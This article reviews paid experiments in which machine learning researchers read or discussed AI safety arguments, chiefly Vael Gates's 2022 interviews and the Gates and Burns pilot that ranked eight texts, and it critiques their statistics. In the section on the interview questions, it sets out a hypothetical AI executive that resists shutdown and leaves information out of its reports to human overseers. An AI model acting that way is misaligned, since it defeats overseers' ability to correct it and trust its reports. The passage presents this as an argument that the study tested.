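# Experiments that paid machine learning researchers to read AI safety texts

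## Why researchers were paid to read about AI risk, and what such a study can measure

In a paid-reading experiment, people are paid to read assigned texts, and their ratings, comments or changes of view are recorded. A few such experiments in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, have involved machine learning (ML) researchers, who build these systems. The main example is a pilot described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), in which about 28 researchers went through eight introductory texts and talks and scored each one. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had also paid researchers for interviews about similar arguments early that year. Related studies include an apparently unpaid reading test, a forecasting tournament that ran for months, and some experiments on people outside the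 profession.

Much of the reading concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of the writers believe that misalignment in a very capable system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The organisers found ML researchers mostly through the author lists of three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Having a paper at one of these is a decent sign that someone does ML research, though many authors are still doctoral students.

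### Who wanted to know

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the top conferences about military AI, which institutions they trusted, and the priority of safety research. Surveys like this already showed ML researchers' opinions, but not how a researcher responds to spending half an hour with a particular argument. Around 2021–22, a number of people wanted to know this because they were trying to recruit ML researchers to alignment work.

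Many of the recruiters came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. The recruiters chose their texts largely by intuition. In *Re: “Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers”*, Gates explained that one list of resources for researchers had begun as an email draft, to which Gates kept "haphazardly adding things" between conversations. Gates and Burns chose the pilot's eight items from a longer list in much the same way, relying on the shared intuitions of people who do outreach and keeping to fairly short pieces.

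The intuitions of people already convinced of AI risk were a doubtful guide to which texts would persuade researchers. An essay that persuaded a philosophy student may not persuade a professor of optimisation. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates similarly warned that young effective altruists sometimes picture researchers as younger, more pliable versions of themselves, whereas people with established careers have worked-out views of the world and need a real dialogue before they change them.

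One reader who commented on the pilot by Gates and Burns said it made a "risky presupposition" that the arguments are correct and only their framing remains to be settled. The complaint is fair, because a study that looks for the best-received text can't show whether the readers who rejected a text had good reasons unless somebody also collects and reads their comments. The pilot did collect them. Not every study aimed to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked what drives the disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested several essays on his own readers to learn which best convinced newcomers. The research group AI Impacts (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, had written up a set of arguments and wanted to know whether the American public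 would also be unmoved by the ones its writers thought weak.

The organisers offered money because conference authors are busy and have no obligation to help them. Gates's cold email to potential interviewees offered a stated sum for a stated amount of time, like any academic survey, and did not mention AI safety.

### Liking, agreeing, worrying, acting

A researcher can like a text, agree with it, become more concerned about AI risk because of it, or do something differently afterwards, and one of these outcomes can occur without the others.

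Imagine a reader called Mira, who trains models to find tumours in scans and had a paper at ICML last year. Someone pays her to read a short, clear essay about how hard it is to specify in code what one wants a system to do. She gives it 6 out of 7 for liking. She also gives it 6 for agreement, because she has lost months to badly chosen objectives. Her worry about AI risk was 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 before the reading, and it is still 3 afterwards. She found nothing in the essay that she didn't already believe, and she expects ordinary engineering to deal with the problem, as it eventually did with hers.

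Mira rates the first essay highly, but neither her concern nor her conduct has changed. She then reads a long philosophical essay on human extinction. She finds it tiresome (2 out of 7) and disputes most of it (3 out of 7), but one step of the argument bothers her for a week. Her worry rises to 5, and in the spring she lets a student start a project on the question. If the purpose was to recruit her colleagues, anyone who chose between the two essays by her ratings would send them the wrong one.

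A rating is a score for a text on liking, agreement, informativeness or something similar. The agreement score measures how close the reader's view is to the author's after reading. It is the easiest to misread as a measure of persuasion, because the reader may have already held that view for years. One commenter on the pilot by Gates and Burns therefore suggested asking how far each piece had shifted the reader's views on existential risk, which the pilot had not done.

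Concern is harder to measure than liking, and the organisers measured it in different ways. Alexander asked people how concerned they were overall, from 1 to 10, and chose that question as his main outcome in advance. AI Impacts asked for the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Field asked readers how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". All three measured stated concern, which is how worried participants say they are rather than what they later do.

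A researcher may think the danger is real and still leave it to others, because changing research topic would mean losing time, reputation and perhaps funding. A commenter on the write-up by Gates and Burns argued more bluntly that even if the risk is high, a selfish person probably acts rationally by continuing AI research. To measure action, an organiser has to follow up months later. Gates did so with the interviewees, and *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023) covers a follow-up after five to six months, though it relied on the researchers' own reports of what had changed.

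### What each design can show

Gates and Burns gave every participant the same eight items in a fixed order, with suggested times totaling three and a half hours. This design suits a small group. Some people often give 6s and others never go above 4, but these habits cancel out of the comparison when everyone scores every item. Dividing the 28 participants among the eight items would have left three or four readers for each.

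The drawback of this design is that one text can affect how a participant judges the next. After a frightening essay, a participant may find the next one tame, or may be readier to believe it. Because everybody read the texts in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of a text from the effect of its position. If the organisers had found a change of view at the end of the afternoon, they could not have traced it to one of the eight texts. The design supports only a ranking of the texts by how much these readers liked them when read in this order.

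With random assignment, each participant reads a single text chosen by chance. Field let the survey software pick one of four excerpts. Alexander used the last digit of the reader's birth date, which is not strictly random but has no plausible connection with views on AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in seniority, prior reading and characteristics the researchers didn't measure. If the groups' answers differ afterwards, the cause is either the texts or luck.

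When few people read each text, luck alone can produce sizable differences between the groups' average answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of *s* points and *n* people read each text, the difference between the averages for two texts has a standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck alone, of *s*√(2/*n*). In Field's study 87 people got past the reading, so each excerpt had about 22 readers. Answers to the nine statements had a standard deviation of around 1.2 on a five-point scale, which gives a standard error of about 0.36. The averages for two excerpts would therefore have to differ by about 0.7 points to rule out luck with the usual 95 percent confidence, which is a large effect to expect from a reading that takes under five minutes.

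An organiser can make the estimate more precise by asking the same question before and after the reading and measuring each person's change, which removes differences in where people started. If *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers, the change has a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1−*r*)), which is smaller than *s* whenever *r* exceeds one half. At *r* = 0.8, a plausible figure for people who answer the same question twice within fifteen minutes, the 0.7 points in the example shrink to about 0.45. But someone who has just answered 3 may repeat that answer to be consistent, or may guess why the question is being asked again. Alexander worried about both problems, and gave the first round of questions to only about half of his readers, which let him check whether asking beforehand changed the later answers.

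A rise between a participant's two answers does not show that the text's argument caused it. The answer might have risen after fifteen minutes of thinking about AI, whatever the participant read. Some participants therefore read a control text, which does not make the argument being tested, for comparison. Alexander used an essay on whether we live in a simulation. AI Impacts used a claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Field used a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention human-level AI or extinction. That is a rather weak control, since an article about the misuse of AI could itself make readers more worried, which would hide part of the other excerpts' effect. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a survey experiment on 1,200 Americans ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), likewise compared a control group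 with three groups that each read a different article.

If organisers assign texts at random, include an unrelated control text, and question participants before and after reading, they can estimate how much more a given text raised concern than the control did, among those participants on the day they read it. Finding out whether the effect lasts requires a follow-up. Without a control text, organisers can only compare the AI risk texts with each other, and those texts may all have had the same effect. If they collect only ratings, even with random assignment, they learn how participants received the texts but not whether the texts changed anyone's mind.

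The organisers also had to decide whether to show readers who wrote each text. Gates and Burns left the authors' names on, so their scores reflect both the text and its author's standing among ML researchers. Alexander removed the names. The combined score may be more useful to an outreach worker, because the text she emails will also carry its author's name, but it is less useful for finding out which arguments are strong.

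Self-selection occurs when the people who choose to take part in a study differ from those who don't. If most of the researchers who accept the invitation are already curious about AI risk, their reactions are a poor guide to how the researchers who declined would react.

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by their guesses about what the experimenter hopes to hear. A participant who thinks the organiser is worried about AI risk may politely report a little more worry than she feels.

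Random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to one another, but participants may still differ from the profession as a whole. The response rate, the share of invited people who took part, gives a rough idea of how large that difference could be. Field put the response rate at about 10 percent. A control text guards against demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want, only if readers don't recognise it as the control.

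The forecasting tournament is the least like a reading test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. Participants wrote arguments for one another and had no set texts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, whereas Gates's email had promised to pay people for their time. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), lists the pay and hours.

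| Study | Year | Participants | Pay | Time asked | Assignment | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | 2022 | 97 AI researchers | Yes | 40–60 minutes (first 11 published) | Similar arguments put to all, in conversation | Views in the interview; self-reported effects 5–6 months later |
| Gates and Burns | 2022 | About 28 conference authors | Yes | 3.5 hours for the readings | All eight items, fixed order | Liking, agreement, informativeness (1–7); comments |
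| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | 2,000 to 10,000 dollars advertised | At least 3 hours a week for 12–16 weeks | No set texts; alone, then in teams | Probability forecasts |
| Field | 2025 | 111 AI experts, 87 past the reading | None mentioned in the consent form | Under 15 minutes | One of four excerpts at random, one a control | Agreement with nine statements, before and after |
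| Alexander | 2016 | About 3,000 blog readers | None mentioned | One essay, plus a follow-up survey | One of five essays by birth date, one a control | Concern (1–10), before (half of them), after, and a month later |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | About 570 members of the US public | None mentioned | One short argument | One of eleven arguments, one a control | Probability of catastrophe, before and after; how compelling (1–5) |

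## The paid interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting reasons why advanced AI might be dangerous and asking what they thought of those reasons. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates found 92 of them through invitations sent at random to researchers from the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML submissions, and the other five through recommendations. Those invited at random chose whether to take part, so the sample was partly self-selected.

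Eighty-six of the interviews were part of an academic study under ethics review. Gates ran the other 11 as a private project, with six conference authors and the five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior. These 11 agreed beforehand to let Gates publish anonymised transcripts. In a reply to a reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that the five had thought about alignment an unusual amount, while most interviewees had not heard of it or thought much about the world 50 years ahead.

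About nine in ten interviewees were men, and 57 of the 97 worked in the United States. The interviewees' median age was about 30, estimated from graduation dates. Doctoral students were the largest group by far, at 38, and only three interviewees were full professors. The results therefore mostly describe people early in their research careers.

### An email offering money for time

Gates's invitation presented the project as a study of how active researchers view AI and the future of their field. It included two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about the attitudes recipients would like their colleagues to have. The sum offered is not public. When asked about the email, Gates gave its format only as "$Y for Z time" and added that the 11 private interviews paid more than the academic study. Gates thought the five recommended researchers would not have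 talked without the money.

Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the conference authors responded to the offer. If that rate holds for the whole sample, Gates must have written to more than 1,800 people to get 92 interviews. Gates said the low rate tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", people who wanted to help, and people who wanted to earn the money, all of whom also had time.

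An invitation to discuss AI risk would have skewed the sample differently, towards people who already had opinions about it. Of Gates's interviewees, 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, so most were probably not already worried about AI risk. Many may have been agreeable people, though, who are more likely to grant an interviewer's point.

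Gates also thought that the interviewer's manner mattered a great deal, and compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are regardless of how strong the arguments are. Gates came across as friendly, knew the technical field reasonably well and had a Stanford position. Another interviewer might have won more or fewer concessions with the same script.

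### What Gates asked, and who agreed

The interviews opened with general questions about the researcher's work, hopes and worries. Gates then briefly described AI's progress since 2012, with the language model GPT-3 as the latest example, and asked whether systems able to do all current human jobs would ever exist, and when. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 researchers said such systems would exist. Of these, 32 percent expected them within 50 years, 40 percent in 50 to 200 years and 18 percent in more than 200 years, while 28 percent gave a very wide range (some people gave more than one answer). The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, and researchers today might well give shorter timelines.

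On the alignment problem, Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, but not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers already struggle to turn such instructions into a mathematical objective that a system can optimise, and they may still struggle when systems are far more capable. Gates then asked what interviewees thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

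The next argument concerned instrumental incentives, the reasons a system might have to seek something only because it helps achieve a goal. The same AI executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It can't maximise profit while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. If humans must approve its plans and want a one-page memo, it also has a reason to leave some information out. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have such incentives, and whether that was dangerous.

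One assistant did most of the tagging for the quantitative analysis, labeling what people said in the transcripts with tags such as "valid" or "invalid". Gates helped and corrected some tags but did not check them all, and both could see the rest of the conversation as they worked. Many interviewees changed position as they talked. Maheen Shermohammed, who wrote the quantitative analysis with Gates's help, counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. That rule is generous, as the table shows. The table's last row is calculated from the other counts by subtraction.

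| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

A majority of participants accepted each argument by the generous count, but neither argument had a majority by the strict count. *Interviews* describes the participants as "pretty split", which is about as strong a conclusion as the coding can support.

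People who rejected the alignment argument often expected normal AI development to solve the problem, though the tag for this answer covered very mixed remarks. Others replied that companies would test their systems before release, that designers would not choose an objective with such consequences, or that alignment does not need to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans are also misaligned with one another and society copes. Interviewees most often answered the instrumental argument by saying that designers would avoid objectives with this flaw, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen people considered misuse of AI a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

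The researchers who raised these objections doubted that anyone would build or release a system with the wrong goal without noticing, or that the damage would be very large. Few of them denied that a system could end up with the wrong goal. A text devoted to proving that objectives are hard to specify would therefore not address what many of these researchers disputed.

Fifty-five people told Gates whether they would work on alignment themselves. Thirteen were interested on some condition, usually that they could learn more first or that someone could offer them a specific research question or an incentive. Three already worked on it. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, would need to see examples of the problem in current systems, or were too far from the forefront of research to be of use.

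These counts overstate the general level of interest, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Among the 50 people with recorded answers to both questions, those who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested or already involved (32 percent) as those who did not (31 percent).

### The follow-up in July

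On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed the 86 participants in the academic study to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The email also included two yes-or-no questions, on whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two (95 percent) replied, so the result doesn't come only from the most enthusiastic interviewees. Forty-two of them (51 percent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) reported new actions.

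Fifty-one percent is a high figure for a single conversation, but these researchers did not necessarily become more worried, because Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. A researcher who became more confident that the arguments fail could also have answered yes. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 percent of the other 35. Shermohammed's interpretation, which seems right, was that even unconvinced people had found the discussion intellectually interesting. However, people who had accepted the argument accounted for nine of the 12 new actions.

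There was also no comparison group interviewed about something else, such as peer review, to show how many of the 82 would have changed their views between February and July anyway. A demand effect is also likely, since the respondents were answering the friendly person who had interviewed them. Politeness is a somewhat less plausible explanation for the 15 percent, since a respondent would have needed some action in mind, but Gates conceded that it was hard to know what a "new action" had been.

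Gates followed up conversations with readings from a growing list of resources, which may also have influenced the researchers. Gates chose the readings partly to suit each person, and very rarely included the section from the "Rationalist" community, which gathers around the web forum LessWrong, unless the subject had come up in conversation and the researcher had reacted well. Gates has published no figures on how many interviewees opened the readings, and none of the three questions in July asked about them. Nobody can therefore tell whether any change in a researcher's beliefs came from the conversation or the readings.

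Oddly, none of the 13 people who had shown an interest in alignment work reported a new action in the follow-up, to which 11 of them replied. All 12 people who did report one had either said no to such work or given no answer about it. Of the 28 people who had said no, seven (25 percent) reported new actions. At that rate, the chance of finding none among the 11 interested people who replied would be about 4 percent. At the whole group's rate of 15 percent, it would be about 17 percent, so the result may be due to chance. Even so, it doesn't support using stated interest to predict what someone will do.

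### Predicting who becomes interested

Gates also wanted to know whether an outreach worker could use a researcher's web page or early remarks to predict how a conversation would go. After spending more than 40 hours on the question, Gates called the process messy, gave up on publishing the full reasoning, and released the conclusions with a shortened appendix.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities more often accepted both arguments (an absolute rank correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So did researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has. Acceptance varied little with age. Specialists in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed more sympathetic than those in computer vision or optimisation, though Gates warned that the comparisons between fields were chaotic and should not be trusted.

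Gates noted that these figures were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Shermohammed compared 12 kinds of answer with 30 personal characteristics, which makes 360 pairs. If none of the pairs were really related, about 18 would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, and 26 did pass. The correlation with university rank has a p-value of 0.002, which means that one at least as strong would appear by chance about twice in a thousand tests. In 360 independent tests, the odds of finding at least one that strong would be roughly even, although this is only a rough guide because the pairs overlap. The correlation is therefore very weak evidence for limiting outreach to highly ranked departments.

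Gates also concluded that believing advanced AI will arrive is close to a prerequisite for concern about its risks. This is plausible almost by definition, and people who thought it would never arrive did reject the arguments more often. The evidence is weaker that this belief is also needed for willingness to do alignment research. Twenty-one people consistently said that such systems would never exist, but only about five of them have a recorded answer on whether they would work on the problem, all of them no.

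Nothing Gates knew about people beforehand predicted whether their beliefs would change. The most useful predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people who answered that question, 24 said yes, and they were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Gates mostly didn't ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed, so 41 percent is too high for the whole group, and the safe estimate is at least 24 of the 97. Part of the correlation may come from people wanting to give the same interviewer a consistent story.

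Gates concluded that outreach needs to give researchers concrete alignment problems close to their existing work, rather than general philosophical ideas. This conclusion rests on the reasons interviewees gave in their own words, and it is better supported than any of the correlations.

### A talk, a way of recruiting and a stock of objections

Gates presented early results on 1 June 2022, in a seminar that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) listed as *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022). The abstract, in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, advertised results from over 70 interviews and repeated the two sample questions from the recruitment email. Gates spent the first 23 minutes describing recent AI systems and making the case for existential risk, then turned to what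 the interviewees had said. Gates invited others to give their own version of the first part without attribution. The talk was soon tested on researchers too, and ranked second among the eight items in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*.

That pilot also reused the basic recruitment method. Gates later founded Arkose, which FAR.AI's staff profile *Vael Gates* describes as a nonprofit supporting machine learning researchers interested in AI safety.

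The permissions from July allowed Gates to publish 83 transcripts, along with the tagged quotations and an interactive walkthrough that pairs common objections with possible replies. Earlier writers on AI risk had often guessed how ML researchers would object to their arguments, but anyone could now read actual objections. Field later drew on the transcripts when writing the statements for his survey.

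## The 2022 pilot in which conference authors rated eight texts and talks

Gates knew from the interviews how researchers objected to arguments about AI risk, but not which existing introductions to the subject they would like. To find out, Gates and Burns, then a doctoral student in machine learning, ran the pilot later in 2022. They invited randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to take a longer survey that included the eight items. The list also had an unrated document of AI timelines and risk projections dated September 2022, so nobody can have finished before that month.

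The table gives the eight items in reading order. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.)

| Position | Author | Text or talk | Part assigned | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) | Whole | 30 minutes, together with Bowman |
| 2 | Sam Bowman, NLP researcher | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022) | Whole | See Russell |
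| 3 | Jacob Steinhardt, ML professor | *More Is Different for AI* (2022) | Introduction and first three posts | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021), a talk | First 37 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grantmaking foundation | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) | Whole, one section optional | 30 minutes |
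| 6 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | *Current work in AI Alignment* (2019), a talk | Whole | 30 minutes |
| 7 | Vael Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), a talk | First 48 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 8 | John Schulman, ML researcher and co-founder of OpenAI | *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) | Whole | 15 minutes |

Gates and Burns arranged the items like a syllabus, with a concise overview first, then detailed arguments for danger, research directions, and finally common misconceptions. They expected the pieces aimed at ML researchers to do best and included some others to see how they compared.

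The suggested times were a little short for anyone who played the talks at normal speed. Participants could read transcripts instead, and Gates assumed that most of those who watched the talks sped them up. Gates and Burns had no viewing data, so they could not check what each participant had finished.

### How many were invited, and what they earned

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns don't say how much they paid the raters or how many people they invited. The closest public figure for the money is a 9,900 dollar grant to Gates to study AI researchers' perceptions of safety, listed in *April 2023*, a report on Long-Term Future Fund grants by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The fund decided on that grant in February 2022, as the interviews were starting, so the money probably went towards them.

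The interviews are again the best guide to how many invitations were sent. Gates usually got a response from fewer than 5 percent of conference authors for those, and at that rate, 28 participants would have required more than 560 invitations. Gates said the pilot had not gone out to "that many people", which might mean a few hundred invitations and a higher response rate than for the interviews, but this is a guess.

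The dropouts are a little easier to estimate. Most items had 28 ratings and some had 29 or 30, so at least 30 people rated something and very few of them stopped partway. Gates's talk came seventh and still had 29 raters. Participants had a good reason to finish, since Gates paid them only afterwards. However, these counts would not include anyone who accepted the invitation, saw the length of the reading list and gave up before rating anything, or anyone whose incomplete answers Gates and Burns left out.

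### The scores

After each item, participants rated how much they liked the content (from "I hated it" to "I loved it"), how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. All three scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

Gates and Burns published a rough ranking for each question, grouping items whose scores were close. In the next table, a range such as 3–5 means that the grouped items share those places.

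| Item | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 4 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 5 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | Not placed | 4–7 | 6 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 | 8 |

The overall column suggests more precision than Gates and Burns claimed. In their summary, they ranked Gates and Bowman as tied behind Steinhardt, followed by Schulman and Russell, also tied. They left Christiano out of the agreement ranking without explanation.

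Steinhardt's series, about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, came first on every question, and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last or joint last on every one. The organisers found the bottom of the list most interesting. The researchers liked the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith least, although effective altruists tend to like them and Gates and Burns thought all three were great.

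### Which gaps are real

The two highest averages for liking were 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the write-up tested whether Steinhardt's lead could be luck, by dividing the difference between the averages by the standard error of that difference:

*t* = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

With 29 raters for each item, this gives a p-value of 0.293, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 29 percent of the time. Gates had not expected a significant difference. The averages round to 5.7 and 5.4, so the 29 raters together must have given Steinhardt only 6 to 10 points more than Gates.

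The commenter's formula assumes that the two sets of scores are independent, which would be right if 29 people had rated Steinhardt and 29 other people had rated Gates. In the pilot, the same people rated both, so any tendency to score high or low cancels out when each person's two scores are compared. Suppose three readers give one item 7, 5 and 4, and another item 6, 4 and 3. The commenter's formula uses only the spread of scores within each item, which is wide enough to give the one-point gap a standard error of about 1.25 and make it look like noise. But every reader rated the first item exactly one point higher than the second.

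A paired test uses that information. It takes each reader's difference, averages the differences, and divides the average by the standard error of the differences. To run it one needs each person's two scores, which are in the anonymised data that Gates and Burns released. The averages alone allow only a range of answers, depending on the correlation *r* between readers' scores for the two items. The standard error of the gap becomes

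√(0.2² + 0.2² − 2*r* × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.28 × √(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.3 the p-value falls to about 0.21, and at *r* = 0.5 to about 0.14. It drops below the usual 0.05 only if *r* is above roughly 0.73, which seems too high for the same people's ratings of a blog series and a recorded talk. The correlation could even be negative, if people who enjoyed one tended to be bored by the other, and then the commenter's p-value was too low. Either way, these scores don't show that researchers like Steinhardt's series better than Gates's talk.

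Some other gaps are much less likely to be due to chance. The standard error of 0.2 implies that individual scores for the top two items had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the same holds for the other items, and *r* is between 0.3 and 0.5, a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points would be statistically significant in a single paired test. But eight items make 28 pairs, so someone who tests them all should expect one or two false positives if researchers like all eight equally. A strict correction for this raises the required gap to about 0.7 or 0.8 points.

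Steinhardt's lead over Carlsmith is very likely too large to be due to chance. Gates and Burns wrote that researchers tended not to like the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith. If that means both averaged at or below the neutral 4, Steinhardt's average was at least 1.7 points higher than either of theirs, and Gates's was at least 1.4 points higher. The order within each group of close scores is not evidence of which pieces researchers preferred, and we can't tell whether the middle group really scored higher than Christiano and Cotra without the individual scores.

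Gates wanted a single test of all eight items that combined the three questions, and looked into analysis of variance, a method for judging whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. But every reader had given three scores to every item, and Gates did not find out how to handle this. Gates gave up on the test, published summary statistics, and offered to share the raw scores with anyone who could do a better analysis.

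A commenter suggested averaging each reader's three answers for an item into one number, then using a version of the method designed for repeated measurements on the same people. This would solve most of the problem. Treating the three answers as if they came from three people would be a mistake, because someone who likes a text is also inclined to agree with it and call it informative. The extra answers therefore add much less information than extra readers would.

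### Did researchers prefer texts by other researchers?

Gates and Burns concluded more broadly that ML researchers prefer pieces aimed at an ML audience, which tend to be by ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This conclusion generalizes from only eight texts and talks. Another hundred readers would make the ranking of these eight more precise, but would not show how researchers receive other technical or philosophical texts.

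Five of the authors did technical research in AI (Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman, Russell and Christiano) and three did not (Gates, Cotra and Carlsmith). The technical researcher ranks higher in 11 of the 15 possible pairings between the two groups. If the author's background had no bearing on the ranking, a result at least this favourable to the technical researchers would still occur about 20 percent of the time. All four exceptions involve Gates's talk. Gates explained that the talk was mostly about what other researchers think, which made up for the speaker not being an AI researcher.

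So the ratings alone are weak support for the claim. The claim is still probably right, because Gates and Burns had expected this result and many of Gates's interviewees had asked for concrete problems close to their own work. The pilot can't show which feature matters, since authorship, intended audience and style overlap heavily among the eight texts and talks.

One commenter suspected that seeing the authors' names had strongly affected the ratings, because a claim that sounds deep from a respected colleague sounds speculative from a stranger. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, for example by crediting Cotra's essay to a well-known ML researcher. Gates agreed that perceived expertise was pretty important, but doubted that there would be enough energy, time, money and access to researchers for such a test. Swapping names would also mean deceiving the participants.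 Removing the names would be more honest and nearly as informative, though some readers would recognise who wrote the well-known pieces, and the talks would have to become transcripts.

### The fixed order and a co-author's talk

The ranking shows no steady decline from fatigue, even though participants had been reading for two or three hours by the end. The last two items came second and fourth overall, and the rank correlation between an item's position in the list and its overall place is practically zero (0.02). Fatigue could still have lowered the late items' ratings, in which case Gates and Schulman would have done even better earlier in the list.

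More worryingly, the three least popular items were the fourth, fifth and sixth. If position made no difference, the bottom three would end up next to each other about one time in nine, so this could easily be chance. But Carlsmith's talk, the fourth item, was the first in-depth argument that advanced AI is a serious risk, and it came directly after the most popular item. It may have suffered from the comparison, and it may also have annoyed readers enough to lower their ratings of the next two items. A commenter argued at the time that people new to AI safety would react very differently to Carlsmith's talk if it came first rather than last, and that this could affect their ratings of everything else.

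Gates and Burns could have dealt with much of this by varying the order. Eight well-chosen orders are enough for each of the eight items to appear once in every position and once immediately after every other item, so 32 participants would have meant four people per order. But this would have disrupted the sequence of the syllabus, and some participants would have read Schulman's replies to common misconceptions before they had seen the arguments that people misunderstand.

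Including Gates's own talk was awkward because Gates was running the study. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and participants had been exchanging emails with Gates and were waiting for Gates to pay them. By the time they reached the talk, they could also easily tell that both organisers supported AI safety work.

When asked about this, Gates doubted that it had changed the results much. Participants seemed happy to be critical in their written comments, and on a quick look, their comments on the talk were about its content and no different in kind from those on the other talks. This is somewhat reassuring, but politeness could raise a score by half a point without showing in the comments. Half a point would be enough to move the talk from the middle group to second place on liking, the rating politeness would probably affect most. It is safest to ignore the talk's rank and use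 the rest of the list. The two organisers' support for AI safety is less of a problem for the ranking, because participants who wanted to please them had the same reason to raise their scores for all eight items.

### What the ratings leave out

One reader pointed out to Gates that an article with nothing about AI risk in it could have won, because none of the three questions covered changes in concern or conduct. The same reader noted that the winner, Steinhardt's series, contains little explanation of the risk. Another reader thought the complaints about speculation and fear supported this criticism, and that researchers were objecting to the content itself, not its presentation.

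In reply to comments like these, Gates agreed that the eight items differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up should have made this clearer. Gates thought the choice between them depended on two questions. The first was whether researchers have to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. If they don't, a text that omits extinction loses little. The second was what researchers think after reading different kinds of text, and Gates conceded that there were no data on this.

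Commenters guessed at how the texts and talks would affect researchers. One expected a typical ML researcher to read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a field of research and hear the basic arguments for catastrophe. This commenter had spent ten minutes skipping through the video. Another thought that an uncontroversial text might do more in the long run, by getting researchers to think about the subject for themselves and making them more open to the arguments about existential risk some months later.

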